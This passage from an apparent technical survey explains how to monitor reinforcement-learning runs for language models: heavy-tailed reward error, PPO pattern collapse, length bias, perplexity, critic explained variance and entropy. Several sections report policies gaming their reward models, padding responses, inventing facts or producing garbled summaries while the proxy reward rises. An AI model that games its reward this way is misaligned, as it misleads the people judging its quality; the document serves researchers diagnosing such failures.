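where $P(t)$ is the reference policy's original probability of exceeding $t$. Take $c = 10$ and a heavy tail with $P(t) = t^{-3}$. At $t = 10{,}000$ the policy needs an extreme response once in 1,000 samples, at a cost of about 0.02 nats per response. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ it needs one in 100,000, and the cost falls to 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, $P(t) = e^{-t}$, the cost is about 10 nats in both cases. So with a heavy tail the policy can get the same gain in average reward for less and less KL, simply by using rarer and more extreme responses. If true utility is light-tailed, it stays near the reference policy's level, which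 means that the rising reward curve reflects no improvement at all.

The researchers then checked whether reward models have heavy tails. They sampled 30,000 sequences of random tokens and scored them with two open reward models, one small and one with 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 responses written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Most of the distributions looked close to normal and therefore light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that the dangerous policies in the theorem could not be found for this reward model, at least with this search method, which could cover only part of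 the vast space of possible sequences.

There are other reasons to doubt that ordinary training would find such a policy. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together. The construction also fails when the reward is bounded, as it is with a checker that returns 0 or 1. They warn that bounding a reward can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent with capped profits would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

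Low KL can be unsafe even when the reward model's error is light-tailed, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty leads to unlimited gains in utility, but Gao and colleagues observed the opposite. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that the errors are not independent, because responses that fool a reward model also tend to be bad. Another possibility they mention is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not. The first explanation seems more plausible given the gymnastics summary, which was highly rated but dreadful, though no one has published measurements of the error tails of OpenAI's models.

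Kwa and colleagues are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed value. They argue from a simple model, without a proof, that once the KL budget is full, a policy can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme and its ordinary responses worse. A flat KL curve would not show this, but the distribution of rewards within a batch might, because the mean would climb while the median stayed flat or fell. If one response in 1,000 were extreme, about two in five batches of 512 responses would contain at least one, so an engineer would need to track the maximum reward over many batches to detect these responses.

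## Reward, length and perplexity in a PPO run that collapsed

People cannot compare responses after every update, so Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance looked for logged numbers that could stand in for their judgment. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), they kept training a chat model with plain PPO until it collapsed, then compared its curves with those of better runs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

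### A reward curve that kept rising

The policy and the reference policy started as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, which the team had fine-tuned on a million instruction examples. Annotators compared 39,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained the reward model on 30,000 of them. The critic started as a copy of the reward model. The training prompts came from a set of 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 prompts that tested harmlessness. PPO sampled responses in batches of 128 and updated the policy and critic in batches of 32. After a short warm-up, the learning rates were 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic.

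The average reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but when people and GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the supervised model, they saw no matching improvement. The policy had found patterns of writing that earned unusually high scores and relied on them more and more. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse and conclude that neither the reward nor the loss shows whether PPO is working. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the reward after the KL penalty should keep rising when training works as intended. That is a fair description of a healthy run, but a rising reward is weak evidence of one because the reward can also rise during pattern collapse.

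Once the reward and the judges disagreed, KL to reference and response length rose markedly, and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its own words, fell markedly.

Much of this comes from the reward model. Zheng and colleagues examined the Chinese test pairs on which it disagreed most with the annotators. Each time, it had scored the noticeably longer response higher, and that response often contained invented facts. When one prompt asked who Zou Kai is, the annotators chose a short, correct answer about the Olympic gymnast, born in Luzhou in 1988. The reward model gave a much higher score to a longer answer, which wrongly stated that he was born in Changsha in 1981 and competed at the Sydney Olympics.

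At every position, the policy either continues the response or ends it. If longer responses tend to score higher, their tokens get positive advantages more often, so PPO makes continuing more likely and the next batch contains even longer responses.

### What perplexity measures

For a response of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right).$$

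A perplexity of 1 means that the policy gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that its uncertainty was, on average, that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. For text sampled from the policy at temperature 1, the log of the perplexity is an estimate of the token entropy, so the perplexity and entropy curves should move together.

Few libraries log perplexity under that name, but TRL users can get a rough value by dividing `objective/entropy` by the mean response length and taking the exponential. An `objective/entropy` of 26.5 with 53-token responses gives $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

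Perplexity falls during a collapse because PPO keeps raising the probability of the same rewarded phrases until the policy gives little probability to anything else. Padding lowers it too. Suppose a 100-token response has a perplexity of 3, and the policy learns to add 100 tokens of stock phrases, each with a probability of 0.99. The perplexity of the whole response drops to 1.74, although the perplexity of the original 100 tokens is still 3. So when length rises and perplexity falls together, it helps to calculate perplexity separately for the first part of the response.

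The KL curve is closely related. If the reference policy scores the same sampled responses, the average KL per token is

$$\text{KL per token} = \log\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{ref}}}{\text{PPL}_{\theta}}.$$

Suppose the policy's perplexity on its own responses has fallen from 3 to 1.5. If the reference policy's perplexity on them is 1.6, the KL is only 0.06 nats per token, and the policy has mostly settled on wording that was also likely under the reference policy. If the reference policy's perplexity is 4, the KL is 0.98 nats per token, and the policy is assigning high probability to text that the reference policy would rarely produce. The reward model is then probably scoring text unlike anything in its training data, which is what Zheng and colleagues think happened in their run.

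Zheng and colleagues also caution against relying too much on the shape of the KL curve. Anthropic had reported that reward grows roughly with the square root of KL, but the relationship seemed weak in the smaller models they trained.

### Reading a histogram of reward scores

Zheng and colleagues also plotted the distribution of reward scores for a random sample of validation prompts at several points in training. The distribution kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse, so the tail is more useful for confirming a collapse than for predicting one. They argue that the highest achievable reward differs between prompts, so the best model should come from before the collapse.

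A mean can't show this change in shape. Suppose 1,000 scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean then rises by 0.5. Every response may have improved by 0.5, or 100 randomly chosen responses may have gained 5 points each while the others stayed the same.

| | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Every response gains 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
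| One response in ten gains 5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 5.0 |

The mean reward curve would look the same in both cases. Logging the median and 95th percentile alongside the mean would distinguish them, and the trainer already has the scores needed to compute both.

However, the responses in the tail aren't necessarily the best or the most heavily exploited. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, point out that a reward model learns only to rank responses to the same prompt. Its loss depends on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. An excellent response to one prompt may score 1 while a mediocre response to another scores 100. The size of the differences between scores can also vary from prompt to prompt.

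A histogram is easier to interpret if it shows each response's score minus the reference policy's average score on the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores on that prompt also removes most of the difference in scale. The histograms should use the same prompts each time, as Zheng and colleagues' seem to, because a new mix of prompts can create a tail by itself.

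### Comparing fixes with the same curves

Having found curves that changed with the collapse, Zheng and colleagues used them to compare ways of preventing it. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made no real difference. Normalizing and clipping them worked better:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and $\delta$ is the limit. With $\delta = 0.3$ the run looked stable for a while, but KL, length and the other metrics were still drifting upward, and the researchers inferred that the run would collapse if it continued. Looser limits gave higher rewards in the second half of training, but this again did not mean that people liked the responses better.

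Clipping probably delays the collapse because it limits the reward any one response can receive without changing which responses get more. If the scores are normally distributed, about 76% of them lie beyond ±0.3 standard deviations, so most responses get either the maximum or the minimum reward. A slightly longer response that the reward model prefers still gets the maximum, so the policy keeps moving in the same direction, but more slowly.

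A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, which grows as the policy drifts, produced a visible correction later in training. KL to the reference model stayed close to zero, yet the responses improved considerably. Of the methods the researchers tested, only penalties on KL or on low entropy kept training stable for long. The entropy penalty was fragile, and changing its clipping threshold by 10% made the runs fail.

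Early in training, length and perplexity changed in much the same way under every method the researchers used, which they suspect reflects a bias in the reward model. An early rise in length therefore does not indicate whether a run will collapse. The runs differed in whether these changes continued.

Their final recipe, PPO-max, combined reward normalization and clipping with a KL penalty and several smaller changes, and training with it remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, annotators preferred its responses 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. But the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice exam questions, fell after PPO training, and adding ordinary pretraining text to the updates reversed part of the drop. The stable training curves did not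 show this decline. The researchers acknowledge that stability does not guarantee better results and that they still lacked a good indicator of performance during training.

Kutalev and Markoff normalized rewards with a moving average and standard deviation, as Zheng and colleagues had proposed, but their runs often diverged suddenly. Normalizing the advantages in each batch worked better, but once the reward stopped growing, the updates stayed just as large while their direction became erratic, and the model slowly deteriorated. They therefore stopped training when any of several benchmark scores began to fall.

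### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data: WebGPT (people's judgments of answers to open questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences).

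They grouped responses from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the average reward rose within each group. In an invented example, 80 of 100 responses before training are short and score 0, and 20 are long and score 1, so the mean is 0.2. After training, only 20 are short and score 0.1, while 80 are long and score 1.1, so the mean is 0.9. The mean rises by 0.7, but responses of the same length improve by only 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from the shift toward longer responses.

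| Data | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, response lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so the 2% is based on few comparable responses. With a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04, the lengths overlapped more, but the share rose to only 15%. The Stack figure may be high because the responses there were close to the length limit from the start, leaving less room to gain reward by writing more.

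Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length, $1 - |\text{len}/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target length. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a 156-token response scored 1 and a 78-token response scored 0.5. A panel of simulated judges built from OpenAI models preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. On RLCD the length formula did slightly better than the reward model, at 64% against 63%.

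Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the supervised model gave longer responses than the length formula did (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of the time. The length-only policy also did worse without its KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the policy from reaching the target length with repetitive text, so it had to learn to write more descriptive responses. They acknowledge, though, that simulated judges may themselves favor length.

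PPO does not always make responses longer. When the researchers trained with a reward model for harmlessness, which tended to score shorter responses higher, length did not increase. The outputs still eventually looked strange, and someone monitoring only length would have missed that failure.

A reward model's bias toward longer responses can be measured before training starts. Kutalev and Markoff tested a reward model on pairs of responses from their own language model, separating the pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. For summarization, the reward model matched people's preferences 72% of the time when they preferred the longer response and 34% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. In seven of ten types of task, it did worse than chance when the shorter response was better. If a reward model fails this test, responses will probably get longer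 early in the PPO run. In their run, length and reward rose together at first, but later the reward continued to grow for other reasons.

### A collapse into short answers

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, saw almost the opposite pattern. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with TRL's PPO trainer, it would suddenly refuse to answer or reply in incomplete sentences. They list a shorter average response, incomplete sentences in randomly displayed samples, and a sudden drop in reward as signs of this failure. Once the reward had dropped, the model did not recover.

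With KL penalty coefficients between 0.05 and 0.3, a weaker penalty led to a higher final reward. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than with 0.05, a result that held across more than 20 runs. Zheng and colleagues also used 0.05, but the threshold depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If the scores are twice as large, the same coefficient has half the effect.

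Lin and colleagues later found in their logs that the critic's loss had increased sharply before or during each collapse, a signal that the next section examines. To recover from collapses, they saved the model at every iteration. After a collapse, they went back three iterations, reinitialized the critic and trained it alone for one iteration before resuming. The run usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations, but it reached a much higher reward first. A checkpoint from just before a collapse is therefore valuable even if nobody yet knows what caused it.

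A collapse can make responses longer while the reward rises, or shorter while the reward falls, so the direction of either curve is not enough to tell whether something is wrong with a run. A sudden change in length or reward is a reason to look at the other curves and read some responses, and a slow change is a reason to check the reward model's bias and get an independent judgment of quality.

### Length curves in reasoning runs

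In a reasoning run, a longer response may contain the work needed to get the answer right. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared policies trained from several base models with different methods of controlling length. In both mathematics and programming, accuracy rose with average length up to an intermediate point, then leveled off or declined. Growth in length can therefore be progress early on and wasted computation later. Because the policies were trained separately, the results don't show where accuracy will peak in any particular run.

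A length curve is more useful alongside validation accuracy. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes a model whose responses kept getting longer during training while neither its reward nor validation accuracy improved. The paper treats growth in length as a side effect of training, not a cause of better reasoning.

The response-length curve is more informative when easy and hard problems are plotted separately. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked problems that the model always solved and problems that it solved less than 60% of the time. Responses to the hard problems grew more, which is consistent with the model using the extra length to explore. But responses to the easy problems also grew, even though GRPO has no advantage to learn from when every response in a group is correct. The paper attributes this to using one policy for both kinds of problem, which lets habits learned on hard problems spread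 to easy ones. Growth is easier to justify when it is limited to hard problems.

Plotting the lengths of correct and incorrect responses separately also helps, since the overall average mixes the two. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's 1,858 correct responses to a set of mathematics problems averaged 3,204 tokens, and its 142 incorrect ones averaged 10,436. If accuracy rose from 93% to 97% and neither average changed, the overall mean would fall from about 3,720 tokens to 3,420. An engineer who saw only the overall mean might worry about this drop, even though it would only reflect fewer mistakes.

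*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found that longer responses were more often wrong, across six sets of problems and even among complete responses well below the length limit. The effect was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained on examples. Hard problems tend to produce both long responses and wrong ones, so the link is not evidence that shortening a response would make it correct.

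Shorter responses can keep the useful parts of the reasoning. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) included a length term in the training reward. As responses became shorter, the share of reasoning steps spent abandoning an approach and going back fell from over 30% to just above 10%. The shares spent checking results, enumerating cases and setting subgoals held steady or rose slightly. When the goal is to cut costs, a breakdown like this is more informative than the length curve.

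A long response can also hit the length limit before it reaches an answer. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), the researchers tried several ways to encourage longer responses. As length grew, fewer responses finished, and accuracy fell with all but one of the methods. They recommend monitoring the share of completed responses during training. TRL's PPO trainer logs a related number, `val/num_eos_tokens`, which counts end-of-response tokens. That count would reveal responses that hit the limit, but it would probably miss the failure that Lin and colleagues saw, in which responses stopped in the middle of a sentence, well short of the limit. Such a response has most likely produced the end token itself, so it would count as complete.

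## Value loss and explained variance in PPO on long reasoning

Lin and colleagues found only afterwards, in their logs, that the critic's loss had jumped around each collapse. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance traced another PPO failure to the critic by plotting its predictions token by token. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

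### Training that shortened the reasoning

The researchers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a few dozen examples so that it wrote its reasoning between two markers before answering. They then trained it with PPO on past problems from the AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, and on some constructed problems. A program scored only the answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The critic started as a copy of a reward model, as is common for chat models.

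Accuracy on the test problems fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. With a length limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME, while GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%. Nothing in the checker's scoring favored short responses, so Yuan and colleagues suspected that the advantages were causing the shortening. They plotted advantage against token position and found that earlier tokens tended to have higher advantages.

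### How the critic's error enters the advantage

Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction at position $t$, an estimate of the policy's average reward from that point on. PPO usually turns these predictions into advantages with Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which compares each prediction with the next one:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

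Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, the prediction after the last token is set to zero, and $\lambda$ is a parameter between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. A prediction that is 0.3 too high then lowers that token's advantage by 0.3.

Below 1, the formula replaces part of the final reward with the critic's own later predictions. This makes the advantages less noisy, but it also lets in errors from later positions. If $e_t$ is the critic's error at position $t$, the error in the advantage is

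$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{l-1} e_{t+l}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the usual default, the second term is mostly an average of the errors over the next few dozen tokens. A constant error therefore cancels almost everywhere except near the end of the response, but an error that changes along the response does not cancel.

### Predicted value by token position

A critic copied from a reward model has this kind of changing error. The reward model learns to score a response only at its end token, so its scores at earlier tokens aren't valid, and they tend to be low. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) printed one reward model's output at every token of a short summary. It gave −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85 at the first three tokens, 0.24 just before the end token and 0.65 at the end token.

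Suppose a critic made these predictions for a response whose reward was 0.65. At $\lambda = 1$, a token with a prediction of −4.87 would get an advantage of 5.52, and one with a prediction of 0.24 would get 0.41. The first token would be reinforced about 13 times as strongly only because of its position.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias makes the policy favor early tokens and so write shorter responses, but they don't explain how. The usual rescaling of advantages is probably the reason. If the code subtracts the batch average from each advantage, tokens far into a long response end up with negative advantages, and the policy learns to avoid the kind of text that appears there.

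When only the end of a response earns a reward, a correct critic's mean prediction across many responses should be the same at every token position and equal to the mean reward. This is because the true value before a token equals the average of the true values after it, taken over the possible next tokens. The plot is flat only if the mean at each position includes responses that have already ended, counted at their actual reward. Leaving them out would create a slope even with a correct critic, because the long responses that remain are more often wrong.

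To correct the starting error, the researchers froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic on them until it predicted their rewards well. After this critic warm-up, which they call value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

### A final reward that fades before it reaches the start

GAE also shrinks the weight of the final reward by a factor of $\lambda$ for each token further from the end of the response. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight falls to about 36% at 20 tokens from the end, 0.6% at 100 tokens, and practically zero at 1,000 tokens. The critic's training targets weight the reward in the same way, so early in a long response the critic learns almost entirely from its own later predictions and can keep repeating an error that the actual reward would have corrected.

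The remedy was to train the critic with $\lambda = 1$, so that it learns from the actual final reward, and to keep $\lambda = 0.95$ or similar for the policy's advantages, which lowers noise. *VAPO* (2025), a follow-up by Yue, Yuan and colleagues at the same company, kept this change and the warm-up and added five others. These include adapting the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length, a wider clip range for rising probabilities, and several samples per prompt.

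| AIME accuracy, % | Yuan and colleagues, 8,000-token limit | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| All changes except critic warm-up | not reported | 11 |
| All changes except separate values of λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| All changes except length-adaptive λ | not applicable | 45 |
| All changes | 41.9 | 60 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 47 (DeepSeek's result) |

The full VAPO method reached a peak score of 60 or 61 in each of three runs. Removing the three critic-related changes one at a time lowered the score by 49, 27 and 15 points, much more than the variation between runs. Without the warm-up, the model collapsed as it did with plain PPO. Removing any one of the other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points.

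The 29.4 is weaker evidence for separate values of $\lambda$ than it appears. Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1, and their run with both at 1 has the same scores on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two rows probably describe the same run. If so, the comparison shows that the policy benefits from a $\lambda$ below 1 (41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99), but it doesn't test a critic trained at 0.95. The VAPO ablation is better evidence on that point, since the paper attributes the loss to the fading reward.

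VAPO's length-adaptive setting is $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens. This gives 0.95 at 400 tokens and 0.98 at 1,000, so the advantage estimate draws mainly on the next 5% or so of the response instead of a fixed 20 tokens. The final reward's direct weight at the first token of a long response is still about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths. The outcome therefore affects the advantages of early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions, which gives a team using this method more reason to plot those predictions by position.

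### The same critic on short summaries

Starting the critic from a reward model can work. Huang and colleagues did this with $\lambda = 0.95$, the same choices that failed on the AIME, when they reproduced OpenAI's summarization experiments with open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their best model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

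Length probably explains much of the difference. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so about 7% of the final reward still reached the first token, and the critic had to estimate values at far fewer positions. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 also constrained the policy, whereas the AIME runs had no KL penalty.

In these runs, the critic gradually came to act somewhat like a reward model that scores every token. The researchers show the rewards and values for one summary that scored 4.50. Every position except the one that receives the score gets only a small KL penalty as its reward, so a working critic should predict roughly the expected final score throughout the summary, and its predictions should no longer start far below zero. The published training curves show the score and the total reward, which both rose, and the KL to the reference.

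Two of their 1-billion-parameter runs reached KLs of about 50 and 85 and earned a higher total reward than the others, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries had no spaces between words. The critic's curves could not have revealed this problem, because the critic predicts the proxy reward and can be very accurate while the policy exploits the reward model.

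### Why value loss misleads on its own

The critic's loss, or value loss, is the average squared difference between its prediction and the actual return, the reward that followed. It depends on how much the returns vary as well as on the critic's accuracy. Explained variance removes that dependence:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (G_i - V_i)^2}{\sum_i (G_i - \bar G)^2},$$

where $G_i$ is the return at token $i$, $V_i$ the critic's prediction and $\bar G$ the mean return. A critic that always predicts the mean gets 0, and a negative value means that it does worse than that constant.

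Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the critic has learned nothing except the overall success rate.

| Success rate | Critic | Value loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | predicts 0.05 everywhere | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 50% | predicts 0.5 everywhere | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | explains 60% of the variance | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 95% | predicts 0.95 everywhere | 0.0475 | 0 |

The loss falls by 81% from the second row to the last, although the critic has learned nothing about which responses will succeed. It doubles from the first row to the third, even as the critic becomes useful. The loss also depends on the scale of the reward. With rewards of −1 and 1, as in the AIME runs, every loss in the table would be four times as large. Many implementations also multiply the loss by one half.

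During a warm-up, though, value loss is reliable because the frozen policy keeps the distribution of returns fixed. Yuan and colleagues saw the loss drop quickly and then decline slowly. They interpret the quick drop as the critic finding the right range of values and the slow decline as it learning which tokens are better. The quick drop would raise explained variance from far below zero to about zero, and only the slow decline would raise it further. A team that ended the warm-up right after the quick drop would have a critic that predicts little more than the average reward.

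After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6% with a 50-step warm-up, 30.1% with a 100-step warm-up and 25.1% with a 150-step warm-up. The researchers suspect that the 150-step warm-up caused overfitting, but it did about as well as the 100-step one on GPQA and slightly better on programming problems, so the evidence is weak. Both ByteDance papers advise continuing the warm-up until value loss and explained variance are "sufficiently low". "Low" must be a slip for explained variance, since a low value means a poor critic.

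### Returns that shift during training

The critic estimates the expected return of the current policy, so it has to change as the policy does, while the reward model stays fixed (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Both ByteDance teams gave the critic twice the policy's learning rate, and the VAPO paper explains that the critic needs to update faster to keep pace.

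If the success rate rises to 95% while the critic still predicts 0.5, the loss is 0.25 and the explained variance, computed as $1 - \text{loss}/\text{Var}(G)$, is about −4.3. But training code often computes explained variance as $1 - \text{Var}(G - V)/\text{Var}(G)$, which ignores any constant offset and gives 0 in this case. Plotting the mean prediction next to the mean return shows the lag whichever formula is used.

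Explained variance can also fall late in a successful run even if the critic is fine, because success rates become similar across prompts and most of the remaining variation in returns is luck that can't be predicted from the prompt. If the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a perfect prediction from the prompt alone has an explained variance of 0.64. If the policy later solves every problem 95% of the time, the best possible value at the first token is 0. Explained variance over later tokens, where the response has begun to go right or wrong, is a fairer test of the critic.

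This matters for interpreting the jumps in critic loss that Lin and colleagues saw. Suppose a critic correctly predicts a 90% success rate, which gives a loss of 0.09. If the policy's success rate suddenly drops to 50%, the loss jumps to 0.41, even though the critic was accurate until then. A spike that coincides with the drop in reward is therefore weak evidence that the critic caused the drop. A spike that comes first, while returns have hardly changed, is much stronger evidence.

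Value clipping complicates the loss further. Many PPO implementations limit how far the critic's prediction can move in one batch, by training on the larger of two squared errors:

$$\max\Big((V - G)^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V,\ V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon',\ V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon') - G\big)^2\Big).$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before the update and $\varepsilon'$ is often 0.2. If the old prediction was 0.3 and the new one is 0.6, the new one is clipped to 0.5. With a return of 1, the logged loss is 0.25 although the actual squared error is 0.16, and the token adds nothing to the critic's gradient.

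A value clipping limit of 0.2 is wide for rewards between 0 and 1 but narrow for a reward model whose scores reach 4.5. A critic whose predictions start at −5 and move 0.2 per batch needs about 25 batches to reach zero. Until then, the share of clipped value updates, which TRL logs as `val/clipfrac_avg`, would stay high.

Some newer critics don't use squared error. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains the critic by classification, so its loss isn't in the same units as a squared-error critic's. The two can still be compared by explained variance, using the mean of the classification critic's predicted distribution as its value estimate.

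### A critic that scores well and ranks badly

A high explained variance does not show that the critic can tell a good reasoning step from a bad one. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports PPO runs with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, after an extensive search for good settings. During training the critic's explained variance rose and its average error fell, as they should in a healthy run. Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, measured against estimates of the true value. An ordinary log would show a lower figure for the same critic, because it uses individual returns, which are much noisier.

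To obtain those estimates, they sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step and averaged the rewards. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the estimate. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model's critic started low and rose to 65%. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance. The critic's errors were also larger for later reasoning steps. The researchers suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there. *TPPO* (2026) likewise found that standard critics fail to track how value changes along a response.

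The two results are compatible because most of the variation in value can come from differences between problems. Suppose the policy solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and each next step raises or lowers the chance by 10 points. A critic that recognizes only the difficulty of a problem has an explained variance of 0.94, even though it cannot distinguish better steps from worse ones. Subtracting each problem's average from both the predictions and the returns before computing explained variance would reduce its score to 0. Teams that sample several responses per prompt can compute this within-problem score without extra sampling.

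VinePPO replaces the critic with nine extra continuations sampled from each step. Each update took longer, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and about two thirds for the larger one, so the ordinary critic was slowing the PPO runs considerably.

### When a poor critic still helps

PPO trained steadily even though its critic could hardly rank steps. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's prediction depends only on the text before the token, so subtracting it changes the noise in the update but not its average direction. A critic with an explained variance of 0.3 reduces the mean squared advantage by 30% compared with subtracting a constant, and one with a negative explained variance increases it. In *EVPO* (2026), the sign of explained variance reliably predicted whether the critic helped or hurt.

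This protection weakens when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the advantage then also depends on the critic's later predictions. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 and got the best results at 1, but the AIME runs did worse at 1 than at 0.95. Responses in the AIME runs could be about eight times as long, so the extra noise from a single final reward may have done more harm than the critic's errors.

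Batch size also matters, because a larger batch averages out noise but leaves the critic's systematic errors in place. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports that PPO generally outperforms GRPO at small batch sizes. At larger ones, GRPO often outperforms PPO that relies heavily on the critic and matches PPO that relies on it lightly.

### Monitoring a run without a critic

*GRPO-λ* (2025) says the critic is usually dropped because it must be accurate at every token, but the only signal is a single right-or-wrong score at the end. Without a critic, a GRPO run has no value loss or critic explained variance to plot. Its baseline is the group's average score, and an engineer can compute explained variance for it by predicting each response's score from the average of the others in its group. In the example with success rates of 90% and 10%, groups of eight give an explained variance of about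 0.59, close to the 0.64 from predicting each prompt's true success rate.

In a PPO run with several responses per prompt, this number can serve as a minimum standard for the critic. A critic that does no better over whole responses adds little to what GRPO gets from averaging, and it requires a second large model.

In GRPO, all tokens in a response share one advantage, so average advantage can be usefully plotted against response length but not token position. If long responses get negative advantages on average, the updates are pushing the policy toward shorter ones, which may be the first sign of the shortening seen in the AIME runs.

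## Policy entropy in reinforcement learning for reasoning

A GRPO run with no KL penalty doesn't log critic error or drift from the reference policy, so token entropy is often the main remaining measure of how the policy's distribution is changing. In reasoning runs, entropy usually falls, and much of the improvement comes while it is falling. Engineers still tend to treat a falling entropy curve as a warning, because a policy that is certain of every token produces nearly the same response each time, which gives it nothing new to learn from.

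### A formula that turns entropy into a score

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula relating entropy to validation score. They trained eleven open models from four families with GRPO, REINFORCE and PRIME, without a KL penalty. Entropy fell steeply at first and then gradually approached zero, while validation scores rose. In the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain.

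With $R$ as the validation score and $H$ as the token entropy, the fit was

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Suppose $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$. The score is then 24% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 39% at 0.25 and 46% at 0.1. At zero entropy $e^H$ equals 1, so the score is $b - a$, or 50%. Entropy cannot go below zero, which makes 50% the ceiling for this model. The last 0.1 nats are worth only 4 points.

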